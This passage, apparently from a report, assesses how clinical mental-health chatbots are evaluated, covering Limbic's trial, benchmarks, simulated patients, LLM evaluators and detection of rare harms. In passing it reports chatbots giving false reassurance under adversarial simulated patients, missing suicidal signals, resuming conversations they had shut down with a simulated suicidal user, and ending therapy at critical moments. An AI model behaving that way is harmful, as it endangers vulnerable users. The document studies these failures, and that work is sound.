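A patient who follows a fixed plan can also make a chatbot look more robust than it is. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 50 distressed patients in long conversations with three general assistants. Some patients kept to a planned path whatever the assistant wrote, while others adapted to its replies. By the end, the assistants had overstepped professional boundaries about equally often with both kinds of patient, mostly by promising that everything would be fine. They took about nine turns to do so with the planned patients and fewer than five with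 the adaptive ones. The adaptive patients also had instructions to look for weaknesses, so adaptation alone may not explain the difference.

### Limbic's trial against human therapists

The most ambitious attempt to test a generative chatbot's clinical skill in live conversation comes from the company Limbic. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, a March 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested software that Limbic wraps around a foundation model.

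Limbic's layer first screens the patient's message for risk and sends an at-risk patient to a human. If it finds no risk, it estimates the patient's state of mind, selects a CBT technique and writes tightly constrained instructions for the model. It then checks that the model's draft reply is safe and follows the instructions before the patient receives it.

The researchers recruited 227 people who had concerns such as low mood or worry and did not report being at risk of harming themselves. They randomly assigned each person to one live, unscripted text session with a licensed CBT therapist, a foundation model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's layer.

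Afterwards, 22 clinicians trained in CBT scored the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which supervisors also use to assess human therapists. It covers eleven skills, such as setting an agenda and helping patients examine their own thoughts, each scored from 0 to 6. This is a competency assessment, which measures how well a chatbot performs clinical tasks.

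The models averaged 4.5 with the layer and 3.2 without it, according to Giese. The clinicians preferred sessions with the layer in 82.7% of comparisons with models without it. Sessions with the layer also outscored the human therapists. Limbic's press release *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that 74.3% of the sessions with the layer scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions.

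The comparison with humans is the weaker part of the study. Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial* reports that only six therapists took part, conducting 26 sessions in total. A tenth of 26 is two or three sessions, so the 74.3% figure depends heavily on how those few transcripts scored. The therapists also had to work by text, without hearing or seeing the patient, which is not how most of them practise.

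The raters may sometimes have guessed which sessions were human. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, 2026), 54 clinicians read replies to invented patient messages and guessed who had written them. They correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's, compared with 50% expected by chance. Whole transcripts contain more clues, and a rater's guess could raise or lower the score.

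Limbic's team led the study, and the company's chief executive, Ross Harper, is a co-author. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could bias the scores, but they don't stop a company from choosing a comparison or scale that suits its product. The layer guides each session from setting an agenda to closing, and that kind of structure earns points on the CTRS. A therapist who sensibly dropped the agenda because a patient had started to cry might lose points.

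Rollwage and colleagues also tested the foundation models GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models varied in quality on their own but scored about the same inside the layer. Testing several models this way is a practical way to prepare for a supplier's changes, and few other developers have published similar tests.

However, the groups for each model were probably small. If the 201 AI sessions were spread evenly over four models, each with and without the layer, there were about 25 sessions per group. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a comparison of two such groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations:

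√(16 ÷ 25) = 0.8

So two models could differ moderately inside the layer without the trial detecting it. Similar average scores are also weak evidence about unusual replies, which may be where a new model differs most.

### Competence and outcome

A high CTRS score means a session looked like good CBT to a trained reader, but the patient may still feel no better a month later. They may not try the exercise at home, for example, or may not believe that a machine's encouragement means anything.

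In McFadyen's trial of Limbic's app, which apparently uses the same layer, people used the app more than a CBT workbook, but symptoms improved no more with the app than with the workbook. A workbook would score very badly on the CTRS because it can't ask a question or respond to an answer. McFadyen's trial and Rollwage's measured different things in different people, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that rating competence in a session can't replace measuring symptoms.

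Rollwage and colleagues also looked at outcomes in ordinary use. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. But the layer operates mainly in structured sessions and little in open chat, so exposure partly measures how much structured therapy people chose to do. As with other links between use and improvement, more motivated users may have both done more structured therapy and recovered more often.

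Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports less favorable evidence of competence from a study at Aarhus University. In the study, 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute session with a CBT chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts, and 30 of the 65 sessions reached 40 points out of 66, the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies.

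If Limbic's figures are averages across the eleven skills, they correspond to about 50 points with the layer, which is above the threshold, and about 35 without it, which is below. The two studies used different raters, so this is only a rough comparison. The Aarhus raters also knew they were scoring a chatbot.

The variation between sessions matters more than the small gap in the averages. A chatbot that scored 38 in every session would be slightly weak but predictable. The Aarhus chatbot was competent with some students and inadequate with others, and nobody knew in advance which it would be. It was better than the human practitioners at warmth and validation, and worse at identifying key beliefs and adapting techniques to the person. Arthur Bran Herbener, who led the study, told Dolan that "good observable skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness".

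Competency assessment is still important because it can help show why a chatbot failed, which a trial that measures only symptoms can't do. A reader of the transcripts may find, for example, that the chatbot offered only sympathy. Assessment is also much quicker than a trial, so a developer can reject a poor version before any patient uses it for six weeks.

### Component benchmarks

A developer can avoid the replay problem by testing parts of a chatbot separately. To test a program that detects off-topic messages, the developer collects example messages, has people label them, and compares the program's answers with the labels. Each message's correct answer is fixed, so the developer can reuse the set after an update.

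Giese gives Limbic's results for ten components. The table shows five of them.

| What the component does | Examples | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flags messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others | 2,626 | 0.69 |
| Detects off-topic messages and attempts to get round the rules | 546 | 0.84 |
| Identifies which of 16 thoughts, behaviours and emotions are present | 11,371 | 0.78 |
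| Detects draft replies that are harmful or break device regulations | 1,400 | 0.73 |
| Predicts whether a reply will keep the patient in treatment | 26,000 | 0.59 |

The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. It doesn't show which kind of error is more common. A score of 0.84 could mean catching 95% of off-topic messages with a quarter of the alarms false, or catching 75% with very few false alarms. The difference is minor for off-topic messages but could be critical for suicidal ones.

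Giese notes that the example counts appear to include examples used to tune the components as well as those used to test them. He would expect an FDA submission to explain how the company chose the examples and what score it had decided in advance to accept.

Components that work well separately can also fail in combination. If the program that identifies emotions labels guilt as anger, the next program may choose an exercise for anger, and the foundation model may deliver it fluently. The patient would then get the wrong help even though every later component worked correctly. Only a test of the whole conversation would reveal this failure.

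Benchmarks of medical knowledge resemble a real conversation even less. In *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-5 scored 90% on a set of exam questions and 41% on the first questions from real patients.

### Simulated patients

Developers test whole conversations cheaply by having a language model play the patient. They write a profile, such as a 40-year-old teacher with moderate depression who avoids talking about her divorce, and instruct the model to stay in character. The chatbot and the simulated patient exchange messages for a set number of turns, and a clinician or another model scores the transcript. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight and repeat them after each update. The simulated patient, unlike a recording, responds to what the updated chatbot writes.

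Individual simulated patients can be convincing. In *TalkDep* (2025), two clinical psychologists talked to twelve of them and rated them an average of 3.92 out of 5 for qualities such as naturalness and realistic symptoms. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people familiar with patients who have substance use disorders also rated the simulations as realistic, and one said it felt like talking to a real person.

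But simulated patients who are believable individually may still be unlike real patients as a group. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with thousands of people who had completed the same questionnaires. Real people with the same depression score have different symptoms. One sleeps badly and has lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. Simulated patients mostly had a little of every symptom. At fairly high scores, at least 99% of them reported all of the first eight PHQ-9 symptoms, compared with roughly half of real respondents.

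They also tended to be more ill than they were supposed to be.

| Depression that the model was told to portray | PHQ-9 range | Median score of simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

A model might reasonably treat "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a score of at least 10. That would explain some of the excess, but the scores were still too high when the researchers described only a mild effect on daily life.

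Such uniform patients can hide a chatbot's mistakes. An assessment program that reported every symptom in every patient would be right almost every time with these simulated patients. When the researchers gave the simulated patients symptom profiles from real people, that program would have been correct for 81% of symptoms, while a proper assessment program was correct for 96% to 98%. Real profiles also restored half to two thirds of the natural variation in interviews. Using them seems to take little extra work, and developers have little reason not to do it.

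Simulated patients also recover too easily. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared 14 combinations of model and simulation method with human conversations about depression. The simulated patients began to move on from describing their problems around the third turn and soon became more positive, whereas more than 40% of the human participants' messages still described problems throughout the first 16 turns. A chatbot that offers a weak suggestion may therefore appear to have helped, because the simulated patient would have become more positive anyway.

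Hoang and colleagues had to use crowd-sourced and acted conversations for comparison because real therapy transcripts are private. Real patients might take even longer to improve, or refuse to continue. A simulated patient has no symptoms to relieve, so the method can't measure benefit, however realistic the conversation becomes.

### Actors and clinicians

Medical schools have long used actors to test trainees, and developers can do the same with chatbots. They write a case, decide what the actor will reveal and when, and have the actor talk to each version of the chatbot. Using several actors for each case helps separate the chatbot's performance from one person's acting.

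*The Average Patient* provides some indirect support for this. It includes a study in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have psychological symptoms after an injury, for a hypothetical tuition cut. They answered "not at all" to symptom questions 90% as often as injured students with the same scores. Models playing injured students did so at most 37% as often. So even untrained people were better than models at leaving out symptoms, which is part of portraying a real patient.

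An actor can also test how a chatbot handles a user who loses patience or misunderstands a question. But actors are expensive and can't easily portray six weeks of depression. They know their distress is pretend, so they are unlikely to become dependent on the chatbot or act on bad advice. The volunteers in Rollwage's study were more realistic in this respect because they talked about their own worries.

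Somebody has to judge the replies no matter who plays the patient, and experienced clinicians don't always agree. *TherapyGym* (2026) cites a reliability of only 0.59 for human raters in the original CTRS research, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Using several raters per transcript reduces the noise, but it won't remove a preference they share. If most clinicians like polished writing, their combined ratings will still favor a polished chatbot.

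Clinicians often judge single replies because this takes less time than judging whole conversations. Lamm's 54 raters gave the model 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and human therapists 3.96. Some described the model's replies as generic or too empathetic. One generic reply may do no harm, but twenty in a conversation would probably make for poor therapy, and a rater who saw only one reply could not tell whether the rest were generic too. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, likewise point out that models had outperformed human counsellors on isolated empathetic replies, but that the models' behaviour over a whole session remained understudied.

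### LLM evaluators

Clinicians can't read every conversation once thousands of people use a chatbot. Limbic had 19,674 conversations from ordinary use, so it built an LLM evaluator, a language model that scores another model's conversations against a clinical rubric. The developer gives the evaluator the transcript, the rubric and usually some scored examples. Clinicians score a sample of the same transcripts, and the developer checks how closely their scores match the evaluator's. Limbic used the transcripts from its trial for this check, and clinicians scored a further 128.

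Agreement with clinicians seems to depend a lot on the question. The evaluator in *TherapyGym* scored CBT skills in ten-turn dialogues, and its scores correlated with clinicians' scores at 0.56 on average. This is close to the 0.59 for human raters, although the two statistics aren't the same. That may be about as well as an evaluator can do with this scale, but the scores are too imprecise for a firm judgement on a single session.

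*VERA-MH* (2026), which covers suicide risk, had better results. Clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on a scale that corrects for chance, and they agreed with the LLM evaluators at least as well. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), raters using the rubric answer fairly specific questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk and guided the user to human care. These are easier to answer consistently than whether a therapist showed understanding. However, all the conversations were simulated, so agreement may be lower for real patients, who can be vaguer about what they intend.

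An LLM evaluator can also rank chatbots correctly but score them too generously. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts gave GPT-5.2's replies an average of 5.30 for overall quality, while the LLM evaluator gave the same replies 6.65. Both preferred GPT-5.2 to the human therapist, but the comparison involved only ten pairs of replies. Such an evaluator could help a developer choose between two versions, but it would be unsafe for deciding whether either met a minimum standard, because a mediocre chatbot might pass.

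Other errors are more systematic. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which LLM evaluators favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own text. Their preference for their own text is a particular concern when one model does several jobs. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients and judged the replies, although the researchers also checked a sample by hand. If GPT-5.2 couldn't identify a certain kind of harm, it might fail both to create a patient vulnerable to that harm and to detect it when it occurred.

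*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) used a panel of four LLM evaluators to reduce the influence of any one of them. This works best if the four make different mistakes, which is doubtful for models that learned from much of the same text. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's August discussion paper suggests that an LLM evaluator should be as independent of the device maker as a human evaluator. Limbic's evaluator would probably not qualify, because the company developed it.

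### When a changed chatbot is a different treatment

A chatbot maker can't show that an updated product is still the same treatment by pointing to identical lessons, as Pear did with Somryst, so it needs another method. According to HLTH (2026), changes to the foundation model, instructions, safety filters and interface can alter performance, and a company might make several such changes in a month.

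The strictest approach is to treat any change to the device as a new treatment. This would be simple to apply, but trial results would often be out of date by the time they appeared, as Woebot's were. It would also discourage companies from fixing dangerous replies, since any fix would invalidate their evidence.

The amount of code or text that changes is a poor guide to how much the change will affect patients. Adding the four words "be warm and reassuring" to a chatbot's instructions could lead it to tell a woman with health anxiety every day that her mole is harmless. Replacing the whole foundation model might affect her less if the software around it tightly limits what it can say. In the trial with Afghan women, the tone of the model's conversations changed when the researchers changed only its instructions.

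A more useful approach is to treat two versions as the same if they behave alike with the same kinds of patient. But average behaviour isn't enough. Suppose a new version scores 0.2 points higher on the CTRS with 90 patients out of 100 and 1.5 points lower with the other ten. The overall average barely moves:

(90 × 0.2 − 10 × 1.5) ÷ 100 = 0.03

If those ten patients all have panic disorder, the new version is a worse treatment for panic. The maker would find this only if it had tested patients with panic disorder separately. The maker therefore has to decide before the update which patients, situations and differences matter. A predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA authorises certain changes in advance, requires the same decision.

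Sometimes the original trial tested something rather different from the product on sale. Rollwage and colleagues studied single text sessions with volunteers. Limbic's voice agent, Unpacked, treats Medicare patients with depression in a series of twenty-minute telephone sessions. The layer may work similarly, but a telephone service must also handle misheard words, long silences and interruptions. Going from text to voice seems a bigger change than Somryst's move to a phone, and the text results can't show how well patients do with the voice agent.

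Tighter constraints make all this easier, because a foundation model with less freedom has fewer ways to change the treatment when its supplier replaces it. Giese expects most medical chatbots to be tightly constrained for this reason. But he notes that a better foundation model may not improve the chatbot if the layer prevents the model from using its new abilities.

So far, there is little sign that constraints reduce quality. Limbic's layer raised scores with all four models, but those models are now old, and the layer may have supplied structure that newer ones can produce without it. The Aarhus chatbot, which a second model steered through the phases of a session, kept to the structure well but was weaker at adapting to individual students. The steering could have caused that weakness, or it could be a limit of the underlying model.

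Woebot's tightly constrained generative version broke none of the team's rules, but users couldn't reliably tell it from the scripted version and were about equally satisfied with both. If a language model is constrained that tightly, a company might do better to write the replies itself and avoid the difficulty of testing the model. To measure the benefits and risks of looser constraints, researchers could randomly assign people to a tightly or loosely constrained version of the same chatbot and compare patients' symptoms and any harmful replies from the chatbot. None of the studies described here has done this.

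## Detecting rare harm

A treatment can help most patients and seriously harm a few. The trials described so far mostly compared average symptom scores, and an average can improve even if one patient in a hundred ends up in hospital. A trial large enough to show an average benefit is usually far too small to reveal a rare harm, and many researchers did not look for one.

### Four kinds of harm

An adverse event is anything medically unwelcome that happens to a participant during a trial, whatever the cause, so even a broken leg counts. The event is serious if it leads to death, disability or a hospital stay, or would have done so without intervention. Taher, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, note that regulators largely agree on what "serious" means, while researchers define milder events in many ways.

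Device-related harm is an adverse event that the product caused or contributed to, so somebody has to judge whether the product played a part in each case. In a trial of EMPOWER, an app that asks people with schizophrenia daily questions to catch a relapse early, the researchers attributed 13 events in 11 people to the app. Some had started to brood because the questions kept reminding them of their illness. One went into hospital briefly with a physical complaint, which they put down partly to feeling overwhelmed after installing the app.

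*Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* reports that about 3% to 10% of psychotherapy patients deteriorate, meaning their symptoms get worse during treatment, and that researchers disagree about whether some worsening is a side effect or a necessary part of therapy. Exposure exercises, for example, are meant to make people temporarily anxious. The rate also depends heavily on how much worsening counts as deterioration. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, 27.6% of app users had a worse PHQ-9 depression score after eight weeks, but only 7.9% had worsened enough to matter clinically.

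A missed crisis occurs when a patient tells a chatbot something that signals danger and the chatbot fails to recognise it or respond properly. It may not lead to an adverse event, for example if the patient then rings a friend. If the patient takes an overdose instead, researchers who haven't read the conversation may record a hospital stay and attribute it to depression. A scripted course creates fewer missed crises because patients have little opportunity to tell it anything.

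### What trials record

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported on adverse events. Across the 13 app groups with usable figures, 6.7% of participants deteriorated, and deterioration was no more common with apps than in control groups. These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary worsening but provide little evidence about rare events.

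Even researchers who discuss safety often don't measure it. Taher and colleagues reviewed 23 studies that addressed the safety of a digital treatment. Eight collected no safety data, and two more recorded only what participants mentioned unprompted. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 studies of self-guided programs for young people. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported results. The trial of the chatbot XiaoE, one of the two trials of generative AI in Yuan's meta-analysis, did neither.

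Two of the trials that Taher and colleagues reviewed tested Sleepio and Daylight, which Big Health later adapted for prescription. The Sleepio researchers recorded no adverse events among 3,755 students, but they relied on students to report them unprompted. The trial's questionnaires showed a sustained increase in symptoms of mania among those who got the program, a possible harm that the researchers did not count as an adverse event. In the Daylight trial of 256 participants, researchers asked about a list of unwanted symptoms and found fewer in the Daylight group. One user reported an adverse event, anxiety about being unable to get into the program.

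None of the 21 pivotal trials that Amyx and colleagues found had adverse events as its primary outcome, because companies run these trials to show a benefit. Researchers therefore didn't choose the number of participants to detect harm.

The chatbot trials vary just as much. Woebot's team checked every generated reply but had no symptom score, so it would have missed a patient who was getting worse. Therabot's staff monitored conversations. However, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, found that such human oversight was limited and that few teams monitored adverse events systematically.

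Dropout makes rare harm even harder to detect. In the trial of the transdiagnostic app, researchers had adverse event data for 211 of 523 app users (40%) and 307 of 522 controls (59%). Among those who answered, 23% of app users and 24% of controls reported suicidal thoughts. But an app user who became more desperate and deleted the app would probably be among the 312 who did not answer. Other researchers use dropout itself to measure harm, which overlooks anyone who was harmed and stayed. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* found that 15 of 77 studies reported adverse events, and that those 15 measured them by the number of participants who dropped out.

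### Skills training and self-harm

The online training mentioned earlier, which increased self-harm, was tested in a very large trial (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*). The trial involved no chatbot or prescription app, but it is probably the best evidence that a sensible digital program can do harm that an ordinary trial would miss.

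Four US health systems routinely gave outpatients the PHQ-9, whose ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Between March 2015 and September 2018, researchers used the answers to identify adults who reported such thoughts on more than half the days in the previous two weeks. They randomly assigned 18,882 of these adults to one of three groups.

All three groups continued with usual care, and the first group received nothing else. Staff also offered the second group care management, with regular messages to assess their suicide risk and encourage suitable follow-up. They offered the third group online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT): mindfulness, observing painful emotions without judging them, acting against the urges those emotions bring, and paced breathing. The training had videos, worksheets and examples from people who had been suicidal,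 and a coach sent encouraging messages for up to a year.

There was good reason to expect the training to help. Full DBT, with structured individual and group therapy, reduces repeated self-harm among people who volunteer for it, as Simon and Shortreed point out in their 2021 presentation of the results, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*.

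*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) is the protocol for a trial that assigned patients before asking for their consent, so those in usual care never learned of the trial. Everyone else received up to three rounds of invitations. The main outcome was a patient's first act of self-harm, fatal or not, in the next 18 months. The researchers identified these acts from medical and death records and used an intention-to-treat analysis, but they lost track of people who left their health plan.

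| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Took up the program | – | 31% | 39% |
| Harmed themselves | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Estimated risk over 18 months | 3.10% | 3.27% | 3.92% |
| Hazard ratio compared with usual care | – | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 97.5% confidence interval | – | 0.84 to 1.37 | 1.02 to 1.64 |

(The paper's abstract gives 3.27% for usual care as well, apparently a misprint. The 3.10% comes from Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022).)

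The hazard ratio means that new cases of self-harm arose at a 29% higher rate among people offered the skills training than among people in usual care. This amounts to about eight more people per 1,000 over 18 months. Across all three groups, 45 people died.

The confidence interval only just excludes no difference, so the result could still be due to chance. It could also be due to biased recording. If the coaching messages made patients more willing to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate, the records would show more self-harm even if no more had occurred. The researchers had planned two checks. When they counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, which is harder to leave out of the records, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91). When they added injuries and poisonings not originally recorded as self-harm, it was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). The first result is some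 evidence against biased recording and the second is compatible with it, but both estimates are imprecise.

If the increase is real, discouragement may explain it. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), the risk was highest among patients who started a program and gave up within three months, and lowest among those who declined outright. In a passage quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, the researchers suggest that some patients "may have been dissatisfied with these limited interventions". Someone who finally accepts help and is shown a breathing exercise may well conclude that nothing will work. But patients chose whether to give up, and those who did may have been more desperate from the start. The same pattern also appeared with care management, which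 did not clearly raise overall risk.

Simon told the Collaboratory that without real-time feedback there is no way to know how a patient is receiving a message. A chatbot gets a reply within seconds, which could be an advantage over a video, provided the chatbot recognises discouragement when a patient expresses it politely.

The trial's safety board met three times a year. An ethics committee had ruled that the board's interim analyses must leave out anyone who had refused a program. Refusers turned out to have the lowest risk, and only the two program groups contained any, so leaving them out made the programs look more dangerous than they were. A warning sign appeared at the board's last review, but it dropped below the threshold when the analysts added the refusers back, and the trial continued. The board was looking specifically for this harm, with thousands of patients enrolled, but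 did not establish it before the trial ended.

A typical trial of an app would have had almost no chance of detecting this difference. The pivotal trials in Amyx's review had a median of 188 participants, or 94 per group. At the rates in Simon's trial, about three people would harm themselves in one group and four in the other. We can use the earlier rule of thumb to calculate how many people a trial would need. The effect size is about 0.045, which is the difference in risk (0.82 percentage points) divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome this rare (about 18 points).

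16 ÷ 0.045² ≈ 7,900 people per group

Even Simon's trial was smaller than that.

### The rule of three

Some harms, such as a chatbot giving a patient instructions for an overdose, hardly ever happen without the product. Researchers can recognise these without a control group, but they need enough patients. If a trial records no such event, the rule of three gives the highest risk still reasonably compatible with that result.

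Suppose the true risk for each patient is p. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Patients with no event | Highest risk still compatible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 106 (Therabot's group) | 2.8%, or 1 in 35 |
| 194 (Rejoyn's group) | 1.5%, or 1 in 65 |
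| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A company that treats 100 patients without serious harm therefore cannot exclude a 3% risk, which would mean 300 cases among its first 10,000 customers. To exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 patients without serious harm. The 3% is an upper bound, and the true risk may well be zero. The calculation also assumes that the researchers followed every patient and would have noticed every case. If 28 of the 100 patients drop out, the remaining 72 can exclude only a risk above 4.2%.

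The same arithmetic applies to replies. Woebot's team found no breach of its rules in 2,207 generated replies, so the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 740. At that rate, a service sending 100,000 replies a day would produce about 136 breaches daily. The actual upper limit is higher, because the replies came from a few dozen users and replies to the same person tend to be alike.

The rule of three doesn't help with self-harm in Simon's trial, because 162 people in usual care also harmed themselves. When a harm is already common among patients, researchers have to show that it happens more often with the product than without it, which requires a large control group.

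### Leaving out patients at high risk

Researchers usually protect participants by excluding those most likely to come to harm. Taher and colleagues found that this was the main safeguard in the 23 studies they reviewed, 12 of which excluded people at high risk of suicide. The trial of generative Woebot and Limbic's comparison with human therapists did the same.

Excluding suicidal patients makes the trial safer, and a small team with no clinician on call should probably do so. But the evidence then covers only the people least likely to be harmed. Suppose 10,000 people eventually use a chatbot, and the risk of a serious event is 4% for the 500 at high risk and 0.1% for the other 9,500.

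| | Users | Risk | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 0.1% | 9.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.3% | 29.5 |

A trial that excluded the first group would suggest about 10 events per 10,000 users, a third of the true rate, no matter how many people it enrolled.

The maker could exclude the same patients on the label. This works reasonably well if a doctor screens each patient before prescribing, but badly for a chatbot that anyone can download. It also doesn't cover a patient who was well in week one and becomes suicidal in week five. Some patients also hide suicidal thoughts from their doctor and might tell a chatbot about them because it isn't a person.

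Researchers can enrol people at higher risk if they prepare for it. Taher and colleagues describe a trial by Mühlmann's team that gave an online self-help course to adults with suicidal thoughts and compared it with a waitlist. The team enrolled 402 people, turned away those who could not name an emergency contact, and asked about suicide attempts. Twenty-two people in each group attempted suicide. Despite the equal counts, there were so few attempts that the course could have lowered the risk by about 40% or raised it by about 80%, so the trial would have missed an increase like the one in Simon's trial.

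The FDA's outside advisers considered a prescription chatbot for depression in November 2025. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted participants to resemble real-world patients and analyses to consider adverse events and false negatives, which for a chatbot would include missed crises. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. A company could follow that advice by enrolling participants in stages, starting with milder cases under close supervision, and limiting its claims to what each stage had tested.

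### A crisis detector at work

Many clinical chatbots use a separate program to check each message for signs of crisis. The program's sensitivity is the share of crisis messages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other messages that it does not flag.

Suppose patients send 10,000 messages, of which 50 signal a true crisis, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

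| | True crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Detector stays silent | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 45 of the 50 crises. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 cases without a crisis, which adds 199 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five is real. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.5% while missing every crisis.

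Alarms become even less reliable if crises are rarer. With five crises in 10,000 messages instead of 50, the same detector would still raise about 200 false alarms and catch four or five crises, so only about one alarm in 45 would signal a real crisis.

A developer can make the detector more sensitive, but this usually causes more false alarms. With 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would miss one of the original 50 crises and raise 995 false alarms. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Clare, a chatbot in Olisaeloka's review, deliberately flags too many messages and sends them to people for review, which is sensible if there are enough reviewers. When another chatbot in the review detects talk of suicide, it stops using its language model and sends prewritten replies that direct the user to crisis lines.

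False alarms can also do harm. A woman who writes that her job is killing her and gets a helpline number for the third time that week may stop mentioning how she feels. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, describes safety features that harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

The example also shows why published detector scores are hard to interpret. This detector would have an F1 score of 0.94 on a test set in which half the messages were crises, but only 0.31 on the 10,000 messages above. Limbic's score of 0.69 for its risk detector could therefore mean different things, depending on how many of the 2,626 examples were crises.

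Fifty crises are also too few to measure sensitivity well. If a detector catches 45 of 50, its true sensitivity could plausibly range from about 78% to 97%. If it catches all 50, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. A test of single messages also does not cover a patient whose danger becomes clear only over an hour, through a lost job, a goodbye to a sister and a question about sleeping pills.

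### Cases, allegations and measured rates

Olisaeloka and colleagues write that chatbot use has been linked to psychosis and suicide, mainly in connection with general-purpose products. The evidence for such links can vary widely. A clinician's report on one patient, if it draws on the chat transcript, can establish what the chatbot wrote and make it plausible that the chatbot contributed to the harm. A claim in a lawsuit that a chatbot contributed to a death is an allegation until a court has tested it. Neither provides a rate of harm, because nobody has counted the similar users who came to no harm or who would have become ill anyway.

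These reports matter for clinical products mainly because many of those products run on similar foundation models. Clinical products add safeguards, but these can also fail. All 21 studies in Olisaeloka's review examined chatbots built for mental health, and they documented failures including missed suicidal thoughts and incorrect clinical information.

Most of the measured rates come from tests in which researchers play the patient. The review of 27 studies cites one that gave five consumer platforms a score of 39% for monitoring, and another in which 88% of chatbots resumed a conversation they had shut down because a simulated user was increasingly suicidal. The review also reports that 78% of its studies raised the problem of inadequate crisis detection, but this is not the rate at which chatbots failed to detect a crisis.

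*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, which covers general assistants and companion chatbots, notes that most studies send a chatbot a single message written by the researchers. Such tests are useful for finding faults, and a chatbot that fails an obvious one should not be treating patients. But the failure rate depends on which messages the researchers wrote. To measure missed crises in a clinical product, researchers would have to read a random sample of real conversations and count how many patients in danger the chatbot failed to direct to help. The sample would have to include conversations in which the detector raised no alarm, because the five misses would all be among those.

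## How much evidence to require before clinical use

The argument for holding chatbots to the standard of prescription apps has three premises. First, a company that says its chatbot treats depression is making the same claim as the maker of a prescription app for depression. Second, the same claim requires the same evidence. Third, the evidence must hold for the product that patients receive. If all three are true, a chatbot's maker has to present at least as much evidence for the version on sale as Otsuka presented for Rejoyn.

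### Objections to equal treatment

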